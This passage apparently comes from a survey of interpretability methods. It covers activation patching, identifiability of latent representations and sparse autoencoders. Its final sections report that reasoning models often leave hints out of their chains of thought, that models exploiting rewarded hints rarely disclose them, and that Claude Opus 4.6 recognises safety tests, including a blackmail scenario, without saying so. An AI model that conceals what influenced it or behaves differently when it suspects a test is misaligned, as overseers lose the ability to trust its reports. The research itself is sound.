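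and stays at 0 for every natural input. An experimenter tries to turn class B into class A by adding the difference between the average states of the two classes, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). This changes the class-B state (0, 0, 1, 0) to (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and u becomes 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 + 0.5 = 0.5. The other two units stay at 0. The network now answers "class A", but only because of a unit that never contributes to that answer in normal use.

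The same vector also changes the other class-B state in the example, (0, 0, 1, 1), to class A. This time it acts through a unit that some class-A inputs do activate. The output changes in the same way in both cases, so we can't tell from a successful intervention which kind of unit the vector acted through.

Grant and colleagues tested three common methods and found that all three moved activations away from their natural distribution. Patching with values from real runs doesn't remove the problem. For example, if natural states fill a disc of radius r around the origin, then (r, 0) and (0, r) are both natural. Patching the second coordinate of (0, r) into (r, 0) gives (r, r), which lies outside the disc.

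An intervention that puts the model in an unusual internal state is often harmless. If the unusual part doesn't affect later layers, their output is the same as for a natural state. Whether an unusual state matters depends on the claim being tested. For example, an intervention may correctly show that a direction affects the answer but mislead researchers about which units produce that effect. Some side effects also appear only in certain contexts, and researchers can't test every context.

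As a partial remedy, Grant and colleagues train the intervention with a penalty that keeps the altered activation close to the average of natural activations that should carry the same information. On a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty reduced the divergence without making the intervention less accurate. In synthetic tasks, interventions with less divergence also worked better on new classes. The researchers caution that reducing divergence makes hidden routes less likely but doesn't rule them out.

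### When a part has more effect than the whole

Researchers can also use training to find the direction to patch. Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for a direction that, when replaced, makes the output match that of another prompt. Makelov and colleagues warned in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) that such a direction can create an "interpretability illusion".

Suppose a state has two coordinates, h = (a, b), and the output is x = b. The coordinate a is 0 for one prompt and 4 for another, while b is 0 for both. Copying the whole state from the second prompt to the first changes the first prompt's state from (0, 0) to (4, 0) but leaves the output at 0, since the output doesn't depend on a.

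If an experimenter copies only the component along the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2, the state becomes (2, 2) and the output rises to 2. This direction combines a, which encodes the difference between the prompts, with b, which affects the output but is the same for both prompts. The network never used a to produce its output, but the patch makes the direction appear to carry the relevant information.

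In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that even intuitive and desirable explanations can meet the definition of an illusion. They argue that Makelov and colleagues observed illusions in practice because of how they trained and evaluated their interventions.

More recently, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, made part of this dispute measurable by comparing each learned patch with a patch of the whole state at the same place. For small changes, the effect of copying the whole state is w · Δ, where Δ is the difference between the two states and w is the gradient of the output measure. If Δ is split into perpendicular parts, their effects add up to this total, so one part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest moves the output in the opposite direction. In the example, copying the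 component along (1, −1)/√2 changes the state to (2, −2) and the output to −2, which cancels the effect of the diagonal direction.

On CausalGym, a benchmark for these methods, DAS typically scores two to three times as high as copying the whole state. Tanyel and Ayvaz traced most of this excess to the usual training objective, which keeps rewarding a larger effect. When they instead trained DAS to match the effect of replacing the whole input, the excess at the last state before the output largely disappeared across 14 models. Inside the network, DAS trained with the usual objective also found directions that changed the output at places where copying the whole state had no significant effect. Much of this extra effect came from changes in attention.

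These results leave open whether a dormant route is an illusion or, as Wu and colleagues suggest, part of the network's causal structure. A large score for a learned direction shows what an intervention can make the network do. Copying the whole state is a better guide for explaining an actual output, because it measures how much of the effect the network itself produces between those two prompts, though it too can miss information that compensating components carry.

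The evidence comes from patching experiments on models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters and no instruction training. Tanyel and Ayvaz warn that their numbers don't carry over to steering or ablation.

### Locating a fact and editing it

If patching identifies where a model stores a fact, that might seem the best place to edit. In 2022, Meng and colleagues used a method called causal tracing to choose where to change a model's weights. The method adds noise to the subject of a sentence about a fact, then restores activations until the model recovers the right answer.

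In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase and colleagues edited facts at different layers and checked whether the edits worked better where causal tracing had found a larger effect. Once they accounted for which layer they had edited, the tracing results explained at most another 3.2% of the variation in editing success. That maximum came from a task much like the tracing experiment itself, in which the edited model had to produce the fact with noise added to the subject.

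Despite this result, causal tracing may still be right about how the model normally recalls a fact. In the toy model x = 3s, the output x depends on s, but an engineer could change x by altering s, replacing the 3, or adding a constant to 3s. The engineer can know that s produced the output without knowing which of these edits will work best.

The distinction still matters for attempts to make models safer. Tanyel and Ayvaz suggest that an edit trained to remove a behaviour may suppress it through a route the network doesn't normally use, leaving the original route in place. They have not tested this, because there is no direct equivalent of whole-state patching for judging ablation, steering or weight changes.

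## Why identical outputs do not fix the internal representation

Two generative models can give every picture or text the same probability and still compute it from different internal states. The proof is short for a generator with a designed latent variable. An intervention shows how one network responds, but another network with the same outputs may respond differently.

### Rotating the latent code

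Suppose the code z of an image generator has K coordinates, each an independent draw from the standard bell curve, and the decoder computes the picture x = g(z). The density of z is

p(z) = (2π)^(−K/2) exp(−‖z‖² / 2)

so the density at a code depends only on the code's length. Now take a rotation matrix R, for which RᵀR = I, and build a second generator with the code z′ = Rz and the decoder

g′(z′) = g(Rᵀz′)

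A rotation changes neither lengths nor volumes, so z′ has the same distribution as z. The second decoder first undoes the rotation, so g′(z′) = g(RᵀRz) = g(z). For any set A of pictures,

P(g′(z′) ∈ A) = P(g(z) ∈ A)

Both generators draw every kind of picture equally often, and no number of samples can reveal which of them made the pictures.

For example, suppose a generator draws circles whose size is 10 + 2z₁ pixels and whose redness is z₂, with negative values for blue. A rotation by 45 degrees gives

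z′₁ = (z₁ − z₂) / √2, z′₂ = (z₁ + z₂) / √2

Solving for z₁ and z₂ gives the size and redness in terms of the new coordinates: the size is 10 + √2 (z′₁ + z′₂), and the redness is (z′₂ − z′₁) / √2.

| Coordinate raised by 1 | Change in size | Change in redness |
|---|---|---|
| z₁ | +2 | 0 |
| z₂ | 0 | +1 |
| z′₁ | +1.41 | −0.71 |
| z′₂ | +1.41 | +0.71 |

A latent traversal, which changes one coordinate and decodes the results, would show that one coordinate controls size and another controls colour in the first generator. In the second, it would show one coordinate for "larger and bluer" and another for "larger and redder". The second generator's coordinates are as independent of each other as the first's, so requiring independence doesn't rule them out.

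The rotation does not change what a linear probe can predict. If w · z predicts the size of the circle, then (Rw) · z′ makes the same prediction. Both generators' codes therefore contain the circle's size, but coordinate 1 is the size only in the first generator.

In practice, training can favour one set of coordinates. The encoder in most variational autoencoders represents uncertainty about each coordinate separately. If it estimates a circle's size more precisely than its colour, its errors in z′₁ and z′₂ are correlated, and it can't represent that correlation. Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius showed in 2019 that this restriction pushes autoencoders towards particular axes. But this preference comes from the form of the encoder, so the axes may not match the properties people care about.

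### A matrix between two layers

Ordinary networks have the same freedom wherever one linear map directly follows another. In an attention head, the matrix W_V turns the vector at one position into a value vector v, and the matrix W_O turns v into what the head adds elsewhere. For any invertible matrix A, one can replace W_V by A W_V and W_O by W_O A⁻¹. The head's output doesn't change, because

(W_O A⁻¹)(A W_V) = W_O W_V

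but the value vector is now Av instead of v.

*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (Thomas, 2025), a theoretical paper without experiments, points out that the effect of an intervention such as "set coordinate 1 to zero" depends on the choice of coordinates. Suppose v = (3, 1) and the next layer computes y = 2v₁ + v₂ = 7. Let A turn v into v′ = (v₁ + v₂, v₂) = (4, 1). The compensated next layer computes y = 2v′₁ − v′₂, which is again 7. Setting the first coordinate to zero gives y = 1 in the original network and y = −1 in the rewritten one, even though the two networks agree on every input without the intervention.

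The disagreement disappears if the experimenter translates the edit along with the coordinates. Subtracting (3, 0) from v gives y = 1. The matrix A leaves (3, 0) unchanged, and subtracting it from v′ gives (1, 1), for which y = 2 − 1 = 1. So a steering vector has a definite meaning as long as it is translated with everything else, but a coordinate's index has no meaning by itself.

Nonlinear steps reduce this freedom. A feed-forward block computes h = σ(W₁x), where σ acts on each neuron separately, for example by replacing negative numbers with zero. Mixing the neurons before σ generally gives a different result from mixing them afterwards, so W₁ cannot absorb an arbitrary A. Thomas applies A after σ and leaves W₁ unchanged, which gives a new description of the same block rather than another block of the same design. The individual neurons therefore have a special role in the computation,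 but they may not be the best units for describing what the block represents, since a concept can be spread over many of them.

### A theorem about disentanglement

Researchers call a representation disentangled if a change in one underlying factor, such as the size of the circle, changes only one of its coordinates. Many methods from the late 2010s tried to learn such representations from unlabelled pictures. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018) that this is impossible without further assumptions.

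Their theorem covers any code with at least two independent coordinates, so that p(z) = Π_i p(z_i). For every such distribution there are infinitely many one-to-one maps f of the codes onto themselves for which f(z) has the same distribution as z, and

∂f_i / ∂z_j ≠ 0

for all i and j at almost every point. A change in any one coordinate of z then changes all the coordinates of f(z).

Rotation leaves the joint distribution of two independent standard bell curves unchanged. It generally changes a uniform distribution on a square, but one can stretch each coordinate into a bell curve, rotate, and squeeze the results back into the square. For example, the point (0.5, 0.84) in the unit square corresponds to (0, 1) on the bell curves. Rotating by 45 degrees gives (−0.71, 0.71), which corresponds to (0.24, 0.76) in the square. Applying this procedure to every point keeps the distribution uniform.

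Suppose a method has found a representation that perfectly separates size from colour. A second generator with the code f(z) would produce the same pictures, but relative to that code the representation is completely entangled. A method that receives only pictures cannot distinguish the two generators, so it must be wrong about at least one.

Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods, seven image datasets and 50 random seeds for each setting. One of the methods was β-TCVAE, the autoencoder whose independence assumption LatentExplainer turned into a prompt. The random seed and training settings seemed to affect disentanglement more than the choice of method did, and the researchers found no way to identify the well-disentangled models without labels. They also couldn't confirm that disentangled representations reduce the data needed for later tasks.

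The theorem does not rule out success in particular cases. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) notes that the theorem ignores any structure real data may have, and that some models may naturally learn the disentangled solution. But if one does, it is because the method's built-in biases match the data, and the pictures alone can't confirm that match.

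### What makes latent variables recoverable

Moran and Aragam (2026), in *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning*, review the assumptions and data that remove the ambiguity. They start from the most general form of the problem. For any invertible map m,

x = g(z) = g(m⁻¹(m(z)))

so m(z) is always a possible code, with g ∘ m⁻¹ as its decoder. An assumption helps if it disallows either the new decoder or the new distribution of codes. Ideally, the only maps that survive are those that reorder the coordinates or rescale each one separately. A size coordinate in centimetres instead of pixels is still a size coordinate.

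Restricting the distribution of the codes can narrow down the possible representations. If the decoder is linear and the coordinates are independent and don't follow bell curves, the data determine the coordinates up to order and scale. Suppose z₁ and z₂ are independent and uniform between −1 and 1. Rotating by 45 degrees turns the square of possible codes into a diamond, and the new coordinates are no longer independent, because z′₁ can reach its maximum of √2 only when z′₂ is 0. The stretch-and-squeeze map from the theorem avoids this dependence, but it requires a nonlinear decoder. Some results also allow nonlinear decoders. For example, having codes that fall into distinct bell-shaped clusters can rule out arbitrary rotations without any labels.

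Restricting the decoder can also help determine the internal representation. One such restriction is to assume that every latent variable has anchor features, which are measurements that depend on that variable alone. In gene data, an anchor might be a gene that responds to only one biological process. Rotating the code makes every anchor depend on several coordinates, so the rotated model violates the assumption.

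Richer data can replace some of these restrictions. Suppose someone photographs each circle, repaints it and photographs it again. The two pictures differ by (0, δ) in the original code and by (−0.71δ, 0.71δ) in the rotated code. Researchers who know that only one coordinate changes between the photographs can reject the rotated code. Several theorems use experiments in the same way. In Perturb-Seq, for instance, biologists switch particular genes on or off and measure the effects on thousands of others. To learn which latent variables cause which others, researchers generally need at least one experiment on each latent variable, even when the decoder is linear.

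Moran and Aragam stress that a recoverable variable may still have no clear meaning. For example, principal component analysis finds the directions in which data vary most, and these are well defined but often have no clear interpretation. Whether a recovered variable should be called "size" depends on what people mean by size, and researchers usually need labels or other outside information to settle that.

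Most of these results concern codes with far fewer dimensions than the data. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) for a language model describes each activation using a dictionary with many more features than the activation has dimensions, so the guarantees don't automatically carry over.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

Rotated codes are different descriptions of essentially one computation, but networks with the same outputs can also differ in the computation itself. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that draw the same picture of a skull.

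The first came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A visitor chose favourites from 15 pictures, and the program made the next generation by randomly altering the networks that had produced those favourites. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre, and returns the pixel's colour. The networks started small and grew over many generations.

The researchers rewrote the evolved skull network as a standard layered network that performs exactly the same computation. They then trained a second network with the same architecture, starting from random weights, to reproduce the skull using 100,000 steps of gradient descent. The two networks produce pictures that look identical.

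This is a stronger match than when two image generators happen to produce the same picture once. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates as input and outputs that pixel's colour, so the finished picture shows the network's output for every input on the grid. Kumar and colleagues compare the picture to a record of a language model's responses to every possible prompt. The two pictures look identical to the eye, but training used a grid of 256 by 256 pixels, and the networks could still differ slightly at points between those pixels.

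In the same way, one can record a single neuron's activation at every pixel and display the values as a picture. The researchers examined these pictures and also varied the weights to see how the skull image changed.

| Test | Evolved network | Network trained by gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron images | Left-right symmetry appears early and persists; separate neurons correspond to the eyes, nose and mouth | No symmetry until the output layer; a patchwork of fine, irregular patterns |
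| Changing one weight | Often a recognisable variation, such as a wider mouth or a wink | Distortions with no clear meaning |
| Changing weights in a random direction | Still mostly recognisable skulls that keep their symmetry | Distortions with no clear meaning |

Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's representation fractured because the network computes the two sides of the skull separately, although one computation could serve both. They also call it entangled because a single weight affects parts of the picture that should be independent. They found the same contrast between trained and evolved networks for a butterfly and an apple. In the evolved apple network, one weight only swings the stem. The researchers chose the sweeps they printed to show both methods at their best and published all the others, but they compared the networks by looking at pictures rather than by computing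 a numerical score.

Given the proof about rotations, the trained network may be just as orderly as the evolved one in other coordinates. The researchers tried to rule this out by redrawing the neuron images along each layer's principal components, and the new images looked only slightly more organised. The sweeps in random directions are better evidence against it. A rotation turns one random direction into another, so if the trained network were a rotated copy of the evolved one, random changes should have preserved the skull about as often in both. Neither test excludes an orderly description that requires a nonlinear change of coordinates.

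Thomas analyses fractured representations as a freedom to reparametrise. On this account, training constrains a network's outputs but not its internal coordinates, so the network can drift among versions that produce the same outputs but respond differently to interventions. This fits the attention head with the inserted matrix well, but it fits the skull less well if the reparametrisation is a simple rotation, because the random sweeps suggest that the two networks perform different computations.

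### From the skull to large models

The skull example shows that very different representations can produce identical behaviour, but not how often this happens in large models. The trained network learned one picture, which contains no information about how skulls vary, and nothing in its training rewarded a weight that opens the mouth. People had selected the evolved network's ancestors, whose images were symmetric before they looked like a skull. Kumar and colleagues think training on millions of skulls might force a network to represent their symmetry once instead of twice, and they suggest testing this with two, four or eight skulls.

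The evidence from large models is indirect. GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in three out of three trials, but it failed each time with chickens, ducks and geese. An OpenAI image generator from 2025 could add an extra thumb to a man's hand but not to an ape's. These failures suggest that the models handled the same task separately in different contexts, although the ape failure could also reflect a lack of training examples with apes. GPT-4 later added up the animals correctly. Its arithmetic might have become unified, or more of the separate pieces might just have become accurate, and if the skull example is a good guide, correct answers can't show which of these happened.

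Better evidence would come from inside a model. Kumar and colleagues cite studies in which a network trained on the board game Othello relied on many local rules, each valid only for certain positions. They also cite the finding that Claude adds 36 and 59 partly by roughly estimating the sum. These cases show that models can solve a task in pieces, but people also estimate sums, and using overlapping methods isn't always a flaw.

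*Are UFOs Real?* (Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up involving two of the original researchers, changed the training instead of the network. They trained an autoencoder to compress and rebuild the hidden activations of a main network, which had to do its own task while keeping those activations easy to rebuild. On the butterfly, this produced almost the same picture as ordinary training but more regular neuron images. Gradient descent can therefore reach more orderly representations without human selection if the objective rewards them.

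They also tested whether such representations are useful in practice. A small transformer learned division modulo 97, where networks often memorise the training examples long before they get new ones right. With the added objective and weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, the median run reached 99% accuracy on new problems in about one twelfth of the training steps needed with weight decay alone. Without weight decay, the objective cut the number of steps by a factor of more than 100. These step counts exclude the computation spent on the autoencoder. The results are good evidence that the objective helps learning on this task, though arithmetic with 97 numbers is far more regular than language.

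### Opening the network leaves a choice of units

Someone with access to both skull networks can read their activations instead of inferring each network's representation from its outputs. Outsiders who can reach a commercial model only through prompts still can't tell from its outputs which representation it has.

Access to the activations doesn't determine the units in which to describe them. The vector (3, 1) becomes (4, 1) in the coordinates of the earlier example, and both descriptions carry the same information. SAEs are one attempt to choose units. If every good SAE found the same features, one could treat them as the natural parts of the network's representation.

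Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested this hope in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They define canonical units as a unique and complete list of features that don't divide further. To test completeness, they moved features from a larger SAE into a smaller one. Some could replace similar features in the smaller SAE. Others improved its reconstructions when added, so they contained information the smaller SAE had missed.

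To test whether the features found by a sparse autoencoder (SAE) divide further, Leask and colleagues trained another SAE on the feature directions of the first. Many directions turned out to be combinations. For example, a feature for Einstein split into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". They recommend either using other methods to look for features that don't divide further, or choosing the size of the SAE to suit the task.

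The penalty that makes SAEs sparse can favour combined features. Suppose a network represents coloured shapes as the sum of a colour direction and a shape direction, each of length 1 and at right angles. With ten colours and ten shapes, an SAE can rebuild every activation from 20 features, using two at a time with strength 1 each. An SAE with room for 100 features can give every combination, such as "red square", its own direction, and then needs only one feature of strength √2 ≈ 1.41. Both rebuild the activations exactly, but the usual penalty adds up the strengths, so it is lower for the combined features (1.41 instead of 2). Finding a "red square" feature therefore doesn't show that the network represents red squares as a unit.

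### Several circuits for one behaviour

The same problem arises for circuits, the parts of a network that together produce a behaviour. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) asked whether the usual tests single out one explanation. They trained networks on simple logical functions and kept the networks small enough to list every candidate explanation.

The XOR function returns 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A network could compute "at least one" and "not both" and check that both hold. Or it could compute "the first without the second" and "the second without the first" and check whether either holds. The two procedures agree on all four possible pairs of inputs, so we can't tell from the outputs which one a network uses.

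Examining the network's internals didn't identify a single explanation either. The researchers found several circuits in the same network that each reproduced its behaviour, and several interpretations that fit the same circuit. They also started from a candidate algorithm and searched for activations that could implement it. More than one algorithm fit the same network, and a single algorithm could match several sets of activations.

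If a network computes an answer twice, either copy alone can reproduce the output, so an explanation that names only one copy is incomplete rather than false. Two incompatible algorithms proposed for the same circuit are a bigger problem, because at most one of them can describe the steps the network takes.

Méloux and colleagues suggest that researchers can accept several explanations as long as each one predicts the network's behaviour and lets people control it. If understanding requires a unique explanation, they suggest that researchers need stricter criteria and should check an explanation in several ways.

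Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, found a more general problem with causal abstraction, a common standard for claims that a network implements an algorithm. To meet this standard, a researcher must find a map between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables, then patch values from another run into the network and check that the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Most researchers use linear maps, but the definition allows any map.

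Sutter and colleagues proved that, under reasonable assumptions, an unrestricted map can match any network to any algorithm. To see why, suppose a network's activation is different for every pair of inputs a and b. A flexible enough map can then compute "both a and b" from the activation, whether or not the network does. When an experimenter changes this variable, the map can turn the change into an activation that produces the output the algorithm predicts, so the network can pass the test without computing the variable itself.

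They confirmed this on language models with random weights, which couldn't choose the right name in sentences like the earlier one about Mary and John. With sufficiently flexible maps, these models still passed the patching test 100% of the time.

Restricting the maps to linear ones prevents this kind of success, but it assumes that networks store information linearly. A linear map may miss a variable that the network stores nonlinearly. Sutter and colleagues conclude that causal abstraction is uninformative without some assumption about how networks store information, and that nobody yet has a principled way to decide how flexible a map may be. A network with random weights is a useful control here, as it is for SAEs. If a map works as well on random weights as on trained ones, its success is not evidence of what the network learned.

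### One representation, different outputs

Knowing a representation also may not be enough to know the output. If we change "a year later" to "a year earlier" in the prompt about the war that ended in 1918, the model should date the treaty to 1917 instead of 1919. Because attention doesn't reach later positions, every activation up to and including "year" is identical in the two runs, at every layer. A perfect description of the activation at "1918" would be the same for both and couldn't explain why the answers differ.

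Later layers can make the same kind of difference. In the toy model from the previous section, the last step computed the output x = 3s from the state h = (s, t). If someone retrains only that step so that it computes x = 3t, the state still encodes the same two numbers, and a probe trained on it would give the same results as before, but the output now depends on t instead of s.

*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) examines the idea that networks represent features as directions, and distinguishes between encoding a feature this way and using it. It argues that researchers should state which of the two they are claiming, and about which feature, because a hypothesis about features in general can't be falsified.

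This looseness has a limit, because the complete state at one layer, across every position, determines the next-token probabilities when the later layers are fixed. But an explanation usually covers much less, such as one feature at one position, and the rest of the state can change what the model does with that feature.

### Whether several descriptions are a problem

A pragmatic researcher can reply that this matters little if a description works. In the original code for circles, raising z₁ by 1 makes a circle 2 pixels larger without changing its colour. In the rotated code, raising both coordinates by 0.71 does the same. Either description can be used to predict every picture and make every edit. On this view, neither is more correct than the other, just as a location can be given in kilometres east and north or as a distance and a bearing.

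The reply also applies to SAEs of different sizes. A small dictionary and a larger one can both be useful, even though neither is complete. A small dictionary with one broad feature may be better for detecting texts about Germany, while finding mentions of Einstein may require a larger one.

When two descriptions of a network make different testable predictions, an intervention can show which one is wrong, so the choice between them is not a matter of convenience. For example, two procedures for checking whether exactly one input is 1 can give the same answers but predict different results if an experimenter suppresses an intermediate step. Similarly, two networks can draw the same picture of a skull but respond differently to small changes in their weights, which matters to anyone who plans to train them further.

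Usefulness for controlling a network is also too weak a standard when the tool is very flexible. The maps of Sutter and colleagues achieved perfect control over networks that had learned nothing. Testing a description on new prompts and on random networks would reveal some of these cases. But several different descriptions may pass, so passing is better evidence that the network can be treated as if it ran a certain algorithm than that it runs that algorithm and no other.

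## When a model's written reasoning and its activations disagree

Many language models write an account of their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before giving a final answer. Suppose a prompt hints that the answer to a question is B, and the model answers B after a page of reasoning that never mentions the hint. If the model would have answered C without the hint, its chain of thought leaves out something that changed the answer.

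### Both an output and an intermediate step

Write c for the prompt, r for the reasoning and y for the final answer. The model samples r and y one token at a time, so

P(r, y | c) = P(r | c) · P(y | c, r)

A model's written reasoning is an output, because the model generates it from the prompt like any other text. It is also an intermediate step, because the attention heads can draw on every reasoning token when the model computes the answer. But the answer also depends directly on the prompt. The heads can still draw on a hint in the prompt, and on activations at the reasoning tokens that carry more information than the written words.

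An explanation e that the model writes after its answer y has the distribution P(e | c, r, y). It may be correct, but it can't have influenced y, because the model had already written y. Changing a sentence in the reasoning r might change the answer, since r comes before y.

Even reasoning that determines the answer can leave out what determined the reasoning. Suppose the hint raises the probability of answering B from 10% to 90%. An experimenter can combine each version of the prompt with the reasoning written for the other version and measure the probability of B:

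| | Reasoning written without the hint | Reasoning written with the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt without the hint | 10% | 80% |
| Prompt with the hint | 30% | 90% |

Most of the hint's effect here passes through the written reasoning, because reasoning written with the hint makes B likely even after the experimenter removes the hint. Yet that reasoning might discuss only chemistry. Someone who checked only whether the answer depends on the reasoning would find that it does, but wouldn't learn about the hint.

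A model's answer can also contradict its written reasoning. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a case in which Claude Opus 4.6 repeatedly answered 48 although its written calculations kept arriving at 24. They had suspected that the model had memorised mathematics problems with wrong answers during training.

### Editing the reasoning

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham and colleagues introduced several tests of whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning. They cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes, paraphrased it, or replaced it with meaningless filler, then had the model answer. Most of their experiments gave eight multiple-choice tasks to a 175-billion-parameter model trained as an assistant.

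In the treaty example, the reasoning might contain "1918 plus 1 is 1919". An experimenter can change this to "1918 plus 1 is 1920" and let the model continue. An answer of 1920 shows that the model used the written sum. An answer of 1919 is harder to interpret, because the model may have ignored the reasoning or processed the sum and corrected it. A model that is good at catching mistakes would therefore look less dependent on its reasoning than it is.

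Lanham and colleagues found that how much a model's answer depended on its written reasoning varied a lot from task to task. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) relays Parcalabescu and Frank's (2024) argument that tests of this kind can be understood as measuring whether a model's outputs are consistent with each other. The tests don't examine the computation inside the model.

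### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

Another kind of test changes the prompt and checks whether the model's reasoning mentions the change. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) recounts a 2023 study by Turpin and colleagues, which showed that suggesting a wrong answer or reordering the options could change a model's answer without a corresponding change in its stated reasoning.

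Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to models trained to reason at length, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, summarises their design and repeats much of it. They took multiple-choice questions from two collections, MMLU (many academic subjects) and GPQA (graduate-level science), and added one of six kinds of hint. The measure counts only questions where the hint changed the answer:

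disclosure rate = (changed answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint) / (all changed answers)

For example, if a hint changes 40 answers out of 100 and the reasoning mentions it in 10 of those 40, the acknowledgement rate is 25%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a rate of 25%, and DeepSeek-R1 had a rate of 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so the omissions were not simply due to brevity. Further training that rewarded correct answers raised the rates modestly before they levelled off. When training taught a model to exploit hints for reward, its reasoning mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

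In a comparable test, reasoning models still disclosed a cue's influence more often than ordinary models did. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found that DeepSeek-R1 did so 59% of the time, compared with 7% for the DeepSeek model without reasoning training. They also present evidence that training with reward models, which score a model's answers, makes models' accounts of their reasoning less faithful.

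Young tested 12 open-weight models on 498 questions. For each question, he picked a wrong answer at random and used it in all six hints. A hint counted as influential if adding it changed the model's answer to the hinted one. Rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and the overall rate was 69.7%. The number of parameters active per token explained only about 7% of the variation between models.

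DeepSeek-R1's disclosure rate was 74.8%, nearly double the 39% in the earlier study. This isn't good evidence that its reasoning became more complete because, as Young points out, his hints were more explicit, the version of the model he reached through a commercial service may have changed, and his judge applied a broader definition of acknowledgment. He also cites tests by Cornish and Rogers on 445 logic puzzles, in which the same model acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. A model's disclosure rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which hints were used.

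The definition of acknowledgment matters almost as much. Young mainly used Claude Sonnet 4 to judge whether the reasoning relied on the hint to reach its answer. A second procedure counted any reasoning that matched certain phrases, such as "the professor believes", as acknowledgment and sent the rest to a panel of three other models.

| Hint | Changed answers | Acknowledged, according to Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to phrases and panel |
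|---|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor favours this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Tags in the prompt list this answer as correct | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The professor row shows the difference between mentioning a hint and relying on it most clearly. Nearly every chain of thought mentioned the professor, but the judge rated only about half as relying on the professor's opinion. The others could mention the opinion, then argue for the same answer on other grounds. A reader of one of these would learn that the hint was there but might conclude that it didn't affect the answer.

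The sixth hint moved the hinted answer to first place and changed only 186 answers. Some of these changes, and some of those in the table, probably had nothing to do with the hint, because any change to a prompt can alter a long chain of reasoning. If 186 answers in the first row also changed by accident, they would be more than a quarter of its 650 cases, and in those cases the hint would have had no influence for the reasoning to disclose. The low figure for earlier answers may therefore exaggerate the problem.

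A rough keyword count also showed that the reasoning mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of cases and the final answer in only 28.6%. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young describes this as suppression, but the prompt told the models to select exactly one answer, so a short reply that omits the hint may just follow that instruction. Either way, someone who sees only the final answer would miss most of the hints mentioned in the reasoning.

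### How far developers can rely on it

A monitor that looks for dangerous behaviour doesn't need a record of every cause. Baker and colleagues argued in 2025 that a chain of thought can be very informative to a monitor even when it is not fully faithful. Researchers use the term monitorability for how well the text lets someone detect the behaviour that matters. For example, a chain of thought could misreport which theorem led to an answer and still reveal a plan to delete files.

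Anthropic's 2026 accounts of its own models fit this view. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write that developers mostly learn that a model has recognised a test when the model writes that it has. Anthropic says that recent Claude models increasingly suspect that its safety scenarios are tests, and that their written reasoning sometimes states this suspicion. But the same publications also describe cases where the suspicion does not appear in the text, and the researchers plan to check activations as well when they audit future models before release. Suspicious remarks in the reasoning are therefore useful evidence of a problem, but their absence is much weaker evidence that there is none.

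### Signs of evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.6

Developers test a model to predict how it will behave in real use, but its behaviour in a test may be a poor guide if it can recognise the test. One of Anthropic's tests puts the model in a simulated company where an engineer plans to replace it. The scenario also reveals that the engineer is having an affair, which the model could use to blackmail him. In one run, Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail him, and its written reasoning never mentioned a test. But a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which describes activations in words, produced the description "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

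To measure how often this happens, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript, excluding tool calls. They generated an NLA explanation at each token and had another language model grade whether it referred to an evaluation. They flagged a transcript if at least one of its 50 explanations did. The difficult part was separating explanations that refer to a test from those that only describe a task's format, such as an exam question. Two of the researchers graded 186 explanations by hand and agreed with the automatic grader on 97% of them.

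With 50 chances per transcript, small errors add up. If the grader wrongly flagged 3% of explanations at random, it would flag

1 − 0.97⁵⁰ ≈ 78%

of transcripts in which there was nothing to find. An agreement of 97% would therefore not be enough by itself, and the measurement needs a comparison with ordinary use. Anthropic reports that the method flagged less than 1% of conversations from users of its chat service who had allowed training on their data. It also flagged 2 of 50 internal sessions with Claude Code, a programming tool, and both of those were about designing evaluations. On ordinary conversations, then, false alarms must be rare.

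Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used 16 evaluations, seven of the model's alignment and nine of its capabilities. The NLA measure exceeded 5% on 10 of them, and on 7 of those 10 the written text never mentioned an evaluation. Written mentions exceeded 5% only in the blackmail test. The NLA measure was 16% on a test of whether the model destroys files while programming, and 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a well-known collection of programming problems.

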